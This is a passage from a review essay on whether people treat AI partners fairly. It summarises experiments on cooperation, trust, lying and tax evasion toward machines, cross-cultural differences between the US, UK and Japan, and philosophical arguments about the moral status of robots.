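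The survey also makes perceived differences in mind an unlikely explanation. Participants thought fair agents were less able to feel than people, but about as able to act and take responsibility. They rated cooperative agents as more able than people to act and take responsibility, and as more trustworthy and likeable, yet cooperated with them less.

### Talking before playing

All the participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment could exchange messages, so it cannot show how much the messages contributed to cooperation. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) varied whether participants could exchange messages. Its 234 participants, at two British universities, played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Three groups knew they were playing with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model,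 and members of a fourth group played with each other.

| Partner | Messages | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | None | 49% |
| **AI** | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| **AI** | Before every round | 85% |

One conversation was enough to produce nearly all of the increase. The messages probably reassured participants about what the AI would do. They did not work by making it friendlier at the start, since it cooperated in the first round of almost every game whether or not it could talk.

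When people could talk before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with each other. The difference was only marginally significant and was no longer clear in the last three games, but there was no sign that people cooperated less with the machine. We can't conclude that talking removed such a gap, because no group played with people without talking. The AI was also a more dependable partner than most people, and when cooperation with it broke down, the participant had almost always defected first.

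Self-interest could explain this cooperation without fairness, if participants expected the AI to respond in kind. Two players who cooperated got 30 points each in a round, and two who defected got 17 each. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. A game lasted five rounds on average, so mutual cooperation throughout was worth 5 × 30 = 150 points to each player. Defecting throughout was worth 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 against a partner who started by cooperating and then answered defection with defection.

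Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies participants followed. With a human partner, the most common was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An estimated 40 per cent of participants followed it with a person, and almost none did with the AI. With the AI, 40 per cent seemed to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent with a person. This difference may not reflect greater generosity towards the AI, because someone who plays tit-for-tat with a partner who never defects also cooperates in every round. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate the two strategies in their data.

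Anwar and Georgalos' participants almost always kept their promises to the AI, whereas those in Wang and colleagues' experiment often broke theirs. The most likely reason for the difference is that Anwar and Georgalos' participants had to face the same partner in the next round.

### Rewards and punishments

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) changed the incentives directly in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All the players were human, but in some groups each player believed the other three were machines. The researchers also varied what players could learn and do after each round.

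| After each round, players could | Contributions with "humans" minus contributions with "machines" (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| **See only the group's result** | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| **See what each player gave** | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| **See this and pay to reward others** | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| **See this and pay to punish others** | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| **See this and do either** | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone or punishments alone made people contribute more with both human and machine partners, but the gap between the two remained. When players could use both rewards and punishments, the gap was no longer detectable, though it could still have been as large as 2.3 tokens.

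Makovi and colleagues suggest that the possibility of punishment discouraged people from testing how little they could contribute and still be rewarded by "machines". They call this explanation exploratory because they thought of it after seeing the data. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three from "machines" tended to contribute less in the next round, while people who had received them from "humans" kept their contributions steady. Players hardly ever punished anyone, so the threat must have mattered more than the punishments themselves.

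Having both options rather than only one raised contributions to "machines" by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to "humans" by 1.0, although the second change was not statistically significant. The gap may therefore have closed partly because people became less generous to each other.

When both options were available, players also rewarded the two kinds of partner differently, giving 46 per cent of the possible rewards to "humans" and 31 per cent to "machines". Rewarding a partner cost money, so people remained less willing to pay to thank a machine even when they contributed as much to its group.

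### One machine among several people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found that labeling a program as a human or an AI made no detectable difference to cooperation, even without rewards or punishments. Each group in the public goods game had three people and a program, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. Everyone received 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, and after each round saw only the group's total contribution.

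The 236 participants contributed about the same in both conditions. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 fewer tokens in the AI groups to 2.95 more. This is better evidence of equality than a non-significant result alone, because the interval excludes a difference of 5 tokens in either direction. However, the researchers did not preregister the 5-token limit. Participants in the two conditions also gave similar answers about how much others thought they should contribute.

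But the program's behaviour made no significant difference either. People gave about the same in groups where it contributed everything in every round as in groups where it contributed nothing. If they could not tell whether the program was contributing, they had little reason to care whether it was human. Mutzner and colleagues accept that showing only totals probably weakened the effect of the label, and they limit their conclusion to groups of this kind.

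Contributions also benefited two other people as well as the AI. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them among four players, so for each token contributed, the giver lost 0.625 tokens and each of the others gained 0.375. Someone who cared only about the two other people therefore had the same reason to give in both conditions. This would also explain an exploratory result from Makovi and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which players who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as players who believed that all of them were human.

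### Learning whom to choose

Experience might also remove the penalty, if people learn that machines are good partners. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 975 people, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* describes two of the experiments more fully.

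In each round, a player called the selector had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned as many as they had decided to. Before deciding, the selector could ask the candidates a question and read their replies. Some candidates were people and others were bots using GPT-4o. Players met different combinations each time.

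In the first experiment, nobody told the selectors that bots were taking part. Bots returned 19.1 points on average and people in the same groups returned only 11.4, but selectors chose the two about equally often. Although the bots' messages were more than twice as long as people's, selectors did not learn to connect longer messages with generosity. Instead, they came to expect too much from people, as if crediting humans in general with the bots' generosity.

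In the second experiment, some selectors saw which candidates were bots. When these selectors invested, they chose a person 59 per cent of the time in the first two rounds but only 42 per cent in the last five. By the end they expected about 18 points from a bot and 13 from a person. Disclosure lowered the bots' chances of being chosen at first but raised them later, because it let selectors learn how each kind of candidate behaved.

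S++, by contrast, never recovered from disclosure. One difference is that selectors could compare bots and people side by side, while Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' participants had only one partner. Another is that the bots' generosity was easy to see, since they returned nearly twice what the selector had invested.

The three-player bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues suggests that experience helps only when the machine is better than the alternative. In this experiment the players labelled AI were really people, so their opponents had no advantage to discover, and the penalty for being labelled AI lasted. It was largest when one player labelled AI faced two labelled human. The player labelled AI then earned 66 pence a round, compared with 88 for the players labelled human. In groups with two players labelled AI, those players earned 76 pence and the player labelled human earned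 87.

A selfish person would also choose a generous bot, so choosing one does not show that people treat it fairly. These experiments did not test whether people would return a bot's favour.

### Giving the machine a gender

Designers often give machines human features in the hope that people will treat them better. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) tested one of the simplest such features, a gender label. The 402 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. Participants also predicted what each partner would do.

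Participants cooperated most with partners labelled female (59 per cent) and least with those labelled male (40 per cent), whether the partner was human or AI. When they defected against a "male" partner, they usually expected him to defect too, but in nearly half of their defections against a "female" partner, they expected her to cooperate. The female label thus led people to expect more cooperation, which some returned and others exploited. Participants exploited female-labelled AI most of all. Gender can therefore make people cooperate more with a machine, but only by bringing in stereotypes about women and men.

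The overall figures are more revealing than those for gender. Cooperation with humans and AI did not differ significantly, but the reasons for defecting did:

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | 51% | 48% |
| **Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate** | 15% | 21% |
| **Defected, expecting the partner to defect** | 35% | 31% |

Bazazi and colleagues found that people exploited AI partners more than human ones but distrusted them less. The two differences nearly cancelled out, so cooperation rates alone would not reveal them. The statistical tests probably make these differences look more certain than they are, because the researchers seem to have counted several choices by the same person as independent. Still, the pattern agrees with Karpus and colleagues' earlier results.

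### Equal cooperation without equal fairness

Expectations can close the gap even if people remain just as willing to exploit a machine. In Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, 54 per cent of participants who expected an AI to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 71 per cent when the partner was human. Among those who expected defection, about 17 per cent cooperated with either partner. If *q* is the share of participants who expect the AI to cooperate, the share who cooperate with it is

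0.54*q* + 0.17(1 − *q*)

In the experiment, the share of people who expected the AI to cooperate, *q*, was 0.52, which gives the 36 per cent cooperation rate that Karpus and colleagues observed. If messages or experience raised *q* to about 0.87, cooperation would reach 49 per cent, the same as with a person, but nearly half of those who expected the AI to cooperate would still cheat it. This assumes that people who became optimistic would behave like those who were optimistic to begin with.

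Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Participants rated fair agents as considerably more trustworthy and cooperative than people, but cooperated with them only about as much. If participants had applied the same standards to both, they should have cooperated more with the fair agents. They also broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to people. Fair agents seem to have made up for this by securing more agreements.

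In some experiments, people cooperate less with machines partly because they expect less cooperation from them. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an earlier account of Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, reports that participants rated AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, at 2.08 compared with 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Better information could remove that part of the difference, but it would not help with someone who already expects the machine to cooperate and sees a chance to exploit it.

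### What other people approve of

The best evidence about norms comes from an experiment in which people's treatment of a machine could affect their reputation. The experiment, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023), had four roles. A helper could share money equally with a beneficiary or keep it all. If the helper kept it, a punisher could give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's. A trustor then saw what either the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to entrust to that person. The table shows what happened when the helper, punisher and trustor were people.

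| | Beneficiary was a person | Beneficiary was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpers who shared** | 86% | 59% |
| **Punishers who punished a helper for not sharing** | 48% | 27% |
| **Trust in helpers who shared** | 68% | 63% |
| **Trust in helpers who did not share** | 14% | 27% |

Sharing with a bot earned a helper nearly as much trust as sharing with a person. The main difference was that refusing to share with a bot did less damage to a helper's reputation and was punished less often. Still, observers trusted helpers who had shared with a bot more than twice as much as those who had refused, and more than a quarter of punishers paid to punish a refusal. This would be unexpected if people saw bots purely as mindless machines, unless they treat generosity to a bot as a sign of how someone will behave towards people.

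Makovi and colleagues think people share with bots mainly to show other humans that they can be trusted. When participants explained their decisions, 47 per cent mentioned moral or other general principles if everyone was human, but only 21 per cent did if the beneficiary was a bot.

Makovi and colleagues then asked new participants whether helpers should share and how many others would agree, which comes close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. The more agreement participants perceived, the more their trust depended on whether the helper had shared. In two more experiments, they told trustors how many people thought helpers should share. Under some conditions, this reduced the difference in how trustors treated bots and humans, and in how they treated people who had dealt with bots and people who had dealt with humans.

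This suggests that part of the machine penalty comes from uncertainty about what others approve of, which neither better-behaved machines nor larger rewards would resolve. A driver who learned that most people think he should let driverless cars in might start doing so. But he might do it only so that his passengers think well of him, and still push in front of the next empty car when he is alone.

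## Does the answer hold in other countries and in everyday life?

Researchers have run most games between people and AI agents in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Karpus and colleagues had already found that Americans readily exploit an AI they expect to cooperate. In the summer of 2021, the team repeated two of its games in Japan, recruiting 600 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and comparing them with the 604 Americans who had played earlier. The participants in Japan read the same instructions in translation and could win roughly as much. The researchers predicted that people in both countries would exploit the AI, though perhaps less in Japan.

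The table gives the share who cooperated, with the figure for a human partner first and the figure for an AI second.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, first player** | 74% / 78% | 68% / 79% |
| **Trust game, second player** | 75% / 34% | 66% / 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% / 36% | 41% / 42% |

In Japan, none of the tests for exploitation found a significant difference between human and AI partners. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people there cooperate equally with both and describe exploitation as absent in Japan, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. When they combined the second players in the trust game with the people in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation, 69 per cent cooperated with a human and 61 per cent with an AI. If that 8-point gap is real, a study of this size had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it.

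There is better evidence that people in Japan exploit an AI less than Americans do. Karpus and colleagues compared odds, meaning the number of people who cooperate for each one who does not. Among American second players, the odds were about 3 to 1 with a person and 1 to 2 with an AI, so the odds with an AI were 0.17 times those with a person. In Japan, the odds with an AI were 0.65 times those with a person. The second ratio is 3.9 times the first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 10.6. The machine penalty in this game is therefore very probably smaller in Japan, but it is hard to say how much smaller. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty among people who expected cooperation was also smaller in Japan, but the difference was not statistically significant.

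A British experiment makes the contrast between Japan and the West look less sharp. Upadhyaya and Galizzi (2023, *In bot we trust?*) told 539 people that a person or a bot had trusted them, then had them play second in the same trust game.

| Second players who split the points equally | With a person | With an AI or bot | Odds with the machine divided by odds with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 75% | 34% | 0.17 |
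| **United Kingdom** | 58% | 42% | 0.52 |
| **Japan** | 66% | 56% | 0.65 |

On this measure, the British result is much closer to the Japanese one than to the American one. The British result was clearly significant partly because the sample was larger. The experiments are not fully comparable, because Upadhyaya and Galizzi used a lottery to decide which participants would receive their winnings. Participants in their study were also less generous to humans. But the Americans in the original experiment may be the unusual group as much as the Japanese.

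### Why might people in Japan exploit an AI less?

Karpus and colleagues' main clue is that people in Japan felt guiltier than Americans about exploiting an AI (2.5 compared with 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 6). They also felt angrier and more disappointed, but still rated their happiness with the outcome at 5.1. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5) than about exploiting an AI, while people in Japan felt about equally guilty in both cases.

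Participants in Japan and the United States did not differ significantly in how guilty they felt about exploiting a person, though they did differ in anger and disappointment. If people in Japan were simply more prone to guilt, or readier to report it, they should have felt guiltier than Americans in this case too. The difference in guilt between the countries was also larger when the partner was an AI. This is only weak evidence against a general proneness to guilt, because the result was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level once the researchers controlled for participants' age, gender, religiosity and experience of game theory.

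A more popular explanation is that Japanese religious traditions include the belief that objects can have souls. Karpus and colleagues did not ask participants about this belief. They did ask how religious participants were, and controlling for this did not change the results for cooperation, but people who don't consider themselves religious may still feel that an object has a spirit. The researchers also cite a study by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain. If people in Japan believe machines can feel more, that could explain their guilt. However, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz asked different people about robots, while the partner in these games was a program without a body, and nobody measured what the players thought it could feel.

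Familiarity with robots is a weaker explanation. Japan supplies more industrial robots than any other country, and people who are used to machines might treat them more like colleagues. But Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies which suggests that people in Japan and Korea see robots more often than people in the United States, Australia and France, but like them less, perhaps because their expectations are more realistic. Familiarity would therefore have to make people treat machines more fairly without making people like them more. The games did not test this explanation either.

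Karpus and colleagues mention two further possibilities. People in Japan may care more about their reputation even when the partner is a machine, or they may be more likely to imagine a person who gains or loses depending on what the AI earns. The second idea fits the finding that people share more with a machine when its earnings go to a person. Telling participants in both countries who receives the money would be an easy way to test it, but the experiment did not do this.

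Expectations do not explain why people in Japan cooperated more with an AI than people in the United States did. Participants in Japan were, if anything, less optimistic about it. Across both games, 57 per cent of them expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 63 per cent in the United States.

The American games with human partners also took place before the COVID-19 pandemic and the Japanese ones during it, so the pandemic might have made people kinder to machines. The pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Americans who played the trust game in 2020 were still keen to exploit an AI. But another study from that year found that some Americans treated computers almost as well as people.

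### Stress, personality and attitudes to AI

In that study, de Melo, Gratch and Krueger (2021), in *Heuristic thinking and altruism toward machines in people impacted by COVID-19*, had 186 Americans play a dictator game with 12 tickets for a $30 lottery. Each participant made six decisions with supposed human recipients and six with computers. They also completed a questionnaire about symptoms of post-traumatic stress resulting from the pandemic. Let *z* be how far a participant's score was above average, in standard deviations. The fitted percentages of tickets given away were

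43.5 + 15.2*z* to a person, and 38.0 + 19.2*z* to a computer.

The gap is therefore about 5.5 − 4*z* percentage points. People with an average score gave a person 5.5 points more than they gave a computer. The gap was 1.5 points for people one standard deviation above average and 9.5 points for people one standard deviation below.

De Melo and colleagues think stress led people to rely on quick, intuitive thinking and so to treat computers by the rules they use with people. They measured intuitive thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The most affected participants gave the tempting wrong answers more often, which statistically accounted for part of the smaller gap. Greater faith in technology accounted for another part.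 Nass and Moon's theory of mindless responses predicts this result.

But the study did not manipulate stress or thinking style, and careless answers could produce much of the pattern. Two thirds of participants scored high enough to screen positive for post-traumatic stress. Those with high scores also gave more wrong answers of every kind, agreed more with statements about technology and scored higher on a morality questionnaire. A participant one standard deviation above average gave a stranger nearly 59 per cent of the tickets, about twice what dictators usually give. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading it might do all these things, and would not notice whether the recipient was a computer. De Melo and colleagues tested distraction as an explanation and found no support for it, but they measured it only by counting wrong answers other than the tempting ones.

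Personality seems to be linked to how fairly people treat both humans and bots. Upadhyaya and Galizzi measured a trait called Honesty-Humility, which covers how sincere, fair and free of greed people are. Each extra point on its five-point scale went with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of returning the partner's trust. Agreeable people also returned trust somewhat more often. Neither trait changed the gap between humans and bots, so fairer people still treated the bot worse. People with favourable attitudes to AI did not repay its trust significantly more often. However, the researchers chose their sample size to detect the gap itself, and testing whether a gap varies with personality usually takes many more people.

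### Lying to a machine

People can also treat others unfairly by lying to them. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, had 468 students in Zurich toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each successful toss earned 2 Swiss francs, and nobody could check their reports. Some students reported to an experimenter over Skype, by voice only or by text. Others filled in an online form or answered an automated system that played the experimenters' recorded voices. The students used the same words whether they reported to a person or a machine.

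No one can tell whether a particular student lied, but the group's results show how much lying there was. Suppose students report every successful toss truthfully and claim success for a share *m* of the unsuccessful ones. Since half of all tosses succeed on average, the reported success rate *p* is 0.5 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2*p* − 1.

| Students reported by | Share of unsuccessful tosses misreported |
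|---|---|
| **Voice call with a person** | 7.6% |
| **Text chat with a person** | 11.8% |
| **Call to a recorded voice** | 20.2% |
| **Online form** | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as on the call. Hearing a human voice made little difference if nobody was listening, which fits poorly with Lombard and Xu's theory that a human-sounding voice is enough to produce a social response. The experiment measured conduct rather than intentions. The researchers repeated the call and the form a year later and got almost identical results.

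Lying took the same money from the experimenters whether students reported to a person or a machine, so the machine was not the victim. The two conditions differed in whether a person heard the lie. Maréchal and colleagues argue that people want to appear honest, and the pattern of lies supports them. If all students were honest, 5.5 per cent would report eight or more successes by chance. The share was 8.4 per cent among those who reported to a person and 20.9 per cent among those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. Students who reported to a person thus seem to have avoided mainly the lies that would look suspicious.

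In a second experiment, new students tossed coins and reported the results, then chose whether to report another round in a call with a person or on a form. About half chose each. For every extra success a student had claimed in the first round, the chance of choosing the form rose by about 4 percentage points. This suggests that students who had probably lied were more likely to avoid reporting to a person. Someone who chose the form might still be fair to a person he had to deal with directly, so studies that assign partners at random may miss some of the dishonesty that machines make possible.

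These results also suggest that politeness to chatbots is weak evidence of fair treatment, since a user can type "please" every day and still give the same chatbot false information whenever doing so benefits them.

### When someone may check

Tax offices and employers increasingly use software to catch dishonesty, so a liar has to consider how good the software is at detecting lies. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, gave 170 German students the chance to lie when either a person or a computer might check them. Each student drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported its number. One winner in each session would receive €15 times the number they reported, unless a check led to a penalty. Nearly every card was a 2, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

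For a student who drew *a* and reported *r*, the chance of a check was *r*/10. If a check exposed a lie, the chance of a penalty was (*r* − *a*)/*r*, so the overall chance of a penalty was (*r* − *a*)/10. A student who drew 2 and reported 6 had a 40 per cent chance of ending with €15 and a 60 per cent chance of €90, for an average of €60, compared with €30 for an honest report. The biggest lie therefore paid the most on average. The rules were the same for both kinds of auditor. Half the students learned the rules, and the other half learned only that a person or a machine would decide.

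| | Honest | Lied, but not fully | Reported 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person, known rules** | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| **Machine, known rules** | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| **Person, hidden rules** | 61% | 19% | 21% |
| **Machine, hidden rules** | 42% | 11% | 47% |

Students treated the human and machine auditors alike when they knew the rules. When the rules were hidden, more than twice as many told the biggest possible lie to a machine as to a person. However, the share who lied at all did not differ significantly across the four groups, and the main comparison under hidden rules covers only 39 liars. The researchers suggest that people who cannot judge the risk may choose between complete honesty and the largest lie, but this alone would not explain why they did so more with a machine than with a person.

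In all four groups, Protte and Mir Djawadi's students typed their reports into a computer, whether a person or a machine would check them later, so nobody was listening when a student lied. This may be why the gap that Maréchal and colleagues found did not appear when the students knew the rules. The experimenters again stood to lose the money, and the auditor, human or machine, lost nothing.

Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023), in *Evading the algorithm*, found a gap that depended on experience. Their 300 participants played taxpayers who chose in each of 45 rounds whether to report honestly or evade tax. Evading gained them 5 tokens if the inspector did not check and lost them 10 if the inspector did. Each participant played 15 rounds against each of three inspectors, described as a human, a "simple algorithm" and a "complex AI", in varying order. All three actually followed inspection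 sequences taken from an earlier experiment.

| Rounds in which participants evaded tax | Human | Simple algorithm | Complex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds 1–15** | 34% | 44% | 46% |
| **Rounds 16–30** | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| **Rounds 31–45** | 28% | 34% | 28% |

At first, people evaded more with both machines than with a human. By the last 15 rounds, they evaded about as often with the complex AI as with a human, but still more with the simple algorithm. Mutzner and colleagues interpret the higher evasion as a sign that people are more willing to break norms when a machine is in control. But participants may also have expected a machine to be easier to outwit. If the chance of inspection is *q*, evading earns an average of 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q* tokens, so it pays only when *q* is below one third. The inspectors checked in roughly 40 to 60 per cent of rounds, so evasion lost at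 least a token a round on average. Evasion could therefore have declined because people learned that it did not pay.

It is also debatable whether anyone in this game was treated unfairly. Evading real taxes leaves other taxpayers to make up the difference or public services with less money, but the game had no other taxpayers or public services. Apart from the word "tax", it was a contest in which each side tried to guess what the other would do. The result is better evidence about how people judge a machine's competence than about whether they think they owe it honesty.

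### Keeping the wrong change

A shopper who notices that a till has charged too little can stay silent without telling a lie. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* reports three studies in which people imagined such a mistake and said what they would do. In the first, 128 people read about a restaurant bill that was too low. On average, they were more willing to take advantage of the mistake if an AI system had made it than if a waitress had. They averaged 4.1 for the AI system and 5.0 for the waitress on a scale from 1 (definitely take advantage) to 7 (definitely not).

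In the second study, 303 people imagined getting home and finding that a shop had charged them $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report the error and how guilty they would feel if they did not.

| | Would report the error | Would feel guilty about not reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cashier** | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| **AI checkout** | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| **Self-checkout** | 4.5 | 4.8 |

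Participants did not think the shop was less likely to discover a machine's error, so fear of being caught does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute the difference to lower guilt. In the third study, people who saw AI as more humanlike also said they would be more likely to report an AI checkout's mistake, but this explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in their answers.

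In each scenario the business loses the money, just as the experimenters did in Zurich. A customer who keeps $15.21 because a self-checkout made the mistake treats the shop less fairly, even if he is thinking only of the machine. Some participants might have worried that a cashier would get into trouble, which would mean a second victim in the human version, but the researchers found no significant difference between empathy for the cashier and empathy for the machines.

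These studies measured intentions, and a person who says he would go back to a shop to pay $15 may never make the trip. Participants also reported their guilt and intentions in the same questionnaire, and people tend to keep their answers consistent within a questionnaire. Still, the results point in the same direction as what students in Zurich did when real money was at stake.

### Driverless cars

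Karpus and colleagues apply their findings to traffic. They cite research in China in which people considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than one with a human driver. That research concerned attitudes, which drivers may not act on. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that if people behave on the road as they did in the games, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York, though they accept that the games may not predict behaviour in traffic.

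There are good reasons to doubt that the games predict how people will treat driverless cars. The AI in the games earned nothing for anyone, but cutting in front of a driverless taxi usually delays a passenger, and people treat a machine better when they know their actions will hurt a person. An empty car on its way to be parked would be closer to the games, though its owner might still lose something from the delay. A driver who cuts in may also cause a crash, a far greater loss than the 60 cents at stake in the trust game. That risk should make him careful around any car, unless he expects a driverless one to brake.

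A road version of the partner-label experiment could separate these motives. Researchers could send identical cars through the same junction, some visibly driverless and others with a person apparently at the wheel, and count how often other drivers let them in. They would also need to vary whether a passenger was visible. If drivers gave way less often to empty driverless cars but treated occupied ones like cars with a person at the wheel, that would show they were being fair to the passenger.

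Unlike pushing in, vandalism usually brings no material gain. Someone who kicks a delivery robot saves no time and earns no money, so researchers can learn little about his motives from games in which people profit by cheating. The owner has to pay for the damage, and a customer may wait longer for a delivery.

Other people could also suffer indirectly. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that people who had just interacted with a bot cooperated less with a human partner. They might have carried over a less cooperative way of playing, or suspected that the second partner was a bot too. Only the first explanation would mean that dealing with machines makes people less fair to those they know are human, so the researchers asked participants how real each partner had seemed.

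## Is it unfair to exploit a machine?

Two thirds of the second players in Karpus and colleagues' trust game kept all the money when an AI had trusted them. An argument that they treated the AI no worse than it deserved needs three premises:

1. People owe fairness only to beings with interests, meaning beings for whom things can go well or badly.
2. Something that cannot experience anything has no interests.
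3. The AI cannot experience anything.

If all three are true, nobody can be unfair to the AI by taking advantage of it. This is the mindless-machine view as a claim about what people owe machines, rather than about how people behave toward them. It follows that exploiting the AI wrongs nobody only if no person loses by it. The argument does not excuse a driver who pushes in front of an empty self-driving car and delays the passenger it is going to collect.

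### Can anyone be unfair to something that feels nothing?

Philosophers usually discuss the link between fairness and interests in terms of moral status. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* (Köhler, 2023) uses a standard definition, on which something has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake. A bicycle has no moral status, so someone who wrecks a borrowed one wrongs only its owner. On what Köhler calls the orthodox view, only things capable of mental states have moral status. Some people disagree and think that an ancient forest matters for its own sake, but even they would probably find it odd to say that taking more than half of an oak's acorns is unfair to the oak. Fairness seems to require interests more clearly than some other moral ideas do.

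The claim that interests require experience is easier to dispute. Those who hold the orthodox view disagree about whether the mental states that matter are conscious experiences, preferences or advanced cognitive abilities. Kant thought that only rationally autonomous beings matter for their own sake. He accepted that animals can feel but denied that people have any direct duties to them, as Flattery explains in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. If preferences are what matter, a chess program that "wants" its opponent's queen might have interests without feeling anything. But a thermostat also has a goal of sorts, and hardly anyone thinks that opening a window is unfair to it. Anyone who thinks the chess program has interests has to explain how it differs from the thermostat without appealing to experience, and complexity alone doesn't seem to be enough.

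Whether a machine can feel depends on the machine. The AI in the trust game reproduced choices that people had made earlier, so we can safely assume it felt nothing. If exploiting it was wrong, the reason must be something other than its feelings.

### Cruelty to things and cruelty to people

Kant's view of animals suggests one such reason. He thought a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer work fails in no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) applies this argument to robots designed to interact with people. In Flattery's version, regularly mistreating robots that seem to feel makes people more likely to mistreat humans. People ought to avoid anything that has this effect, so they ought not to mistreat such robots. This is compatible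 with every premise of the mindless-machine argument, because the duty is owed to other people.

The argument depends on people reacting to robots somewhat as they react to living things, and there is good evidence that they do. In a workshop that Flattery describes, Darling had groups play with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes and then told them to destroy the robots. Everyone refused, although they knew the dinosaurs felt nothing. A humanlike body may not be necessary. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), participants felt more sympathy for a device when they saw aggressive behaviour towards it (4.3 on average) than neutral behaviour (2.9). They considered a smart speaker more mistreated than a robot or a tablet.

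It is much less clear that mistreating robots changes how people treat one another. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, notes that even the evidence about animals is only a correlation. People who abuse animals may also be more likely to abuse children because they are aggressive, rather than because abusing animals has hardened them. The case is weaker still for robots, since people believe a dog yelps because it is in pain but do not believe this of a robot. Sweeney compares a social robot to a character in a film. An audience may leave the cinema in tears and be laughing a few minutes later, because they know nobody really suffered.

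Flattery replies that people's moral reactions often don't depend on what they believe. A video of an employee kicking a robot dog upset many people, though nobody thought the robot could suffer. If people get used to suppressing such reactions, they may also react less when a person is in pain. This is plausible, but Flattery knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly.

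More recent experiments come closer to testing Kant's argument but don't settle it. In two experiments with 4,171 participants, Harrell and Traeger (2025) found that people cooperated less with a human partner after playing with a bot. In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025), 158 people worked on a language task with either a person or a chatbot, and working with the chatbot made them less prosocial. But both studies compared dealing with a machine to dealing with a person. A direct test would require randomly assigning people to treat a machine badly or well and comparing the two groups. If any contact with machines makes people less generous, the remedy is to spend less time with machines, and being fair to them may not help.

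Even if cruelty to robots hardens people, exploiting a program in a game may not. Flattery's argument concerns robots that look and act as if they can feel. The AI in the trust game had no face and didn't protest when someone kept its points, so players had little sympathy to suppress. A better version of the argument would be that people who get used to cheating a cooperative machine will start cheating cooperative people. That is possible, but people learn to bluff at poker without lying to their friends, so this claim needs its own evidence.

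### Should equal behaviour earn equal treatment?

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends "ethical behaviourism", the view that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, people should give it the same status. He challenges the idea that people can dismiss a machine's apparent feelings because it is a machine.

Danaher treats behaviour as evidence of pain, without claiming that pain is nothing but behaviour. Nobody can observe another creature's pain, so people infer it from what the creature does, such as crying out and avoiding whatever hurt it. Someone who accepts this evidence for a dog must either accept it for a robot that behaves in the same way or reconsider relying on it for the dog. If a man discovered that his wife of twenty years was an alien with a silicon-based body, Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to stop treating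 her as a person, since she would be as loving as ever. Robots can still deceive people, but only their further behaviour can reveal the deception, just as a friend who fakes a limp at the office is found out when he sprints down the street the next day.

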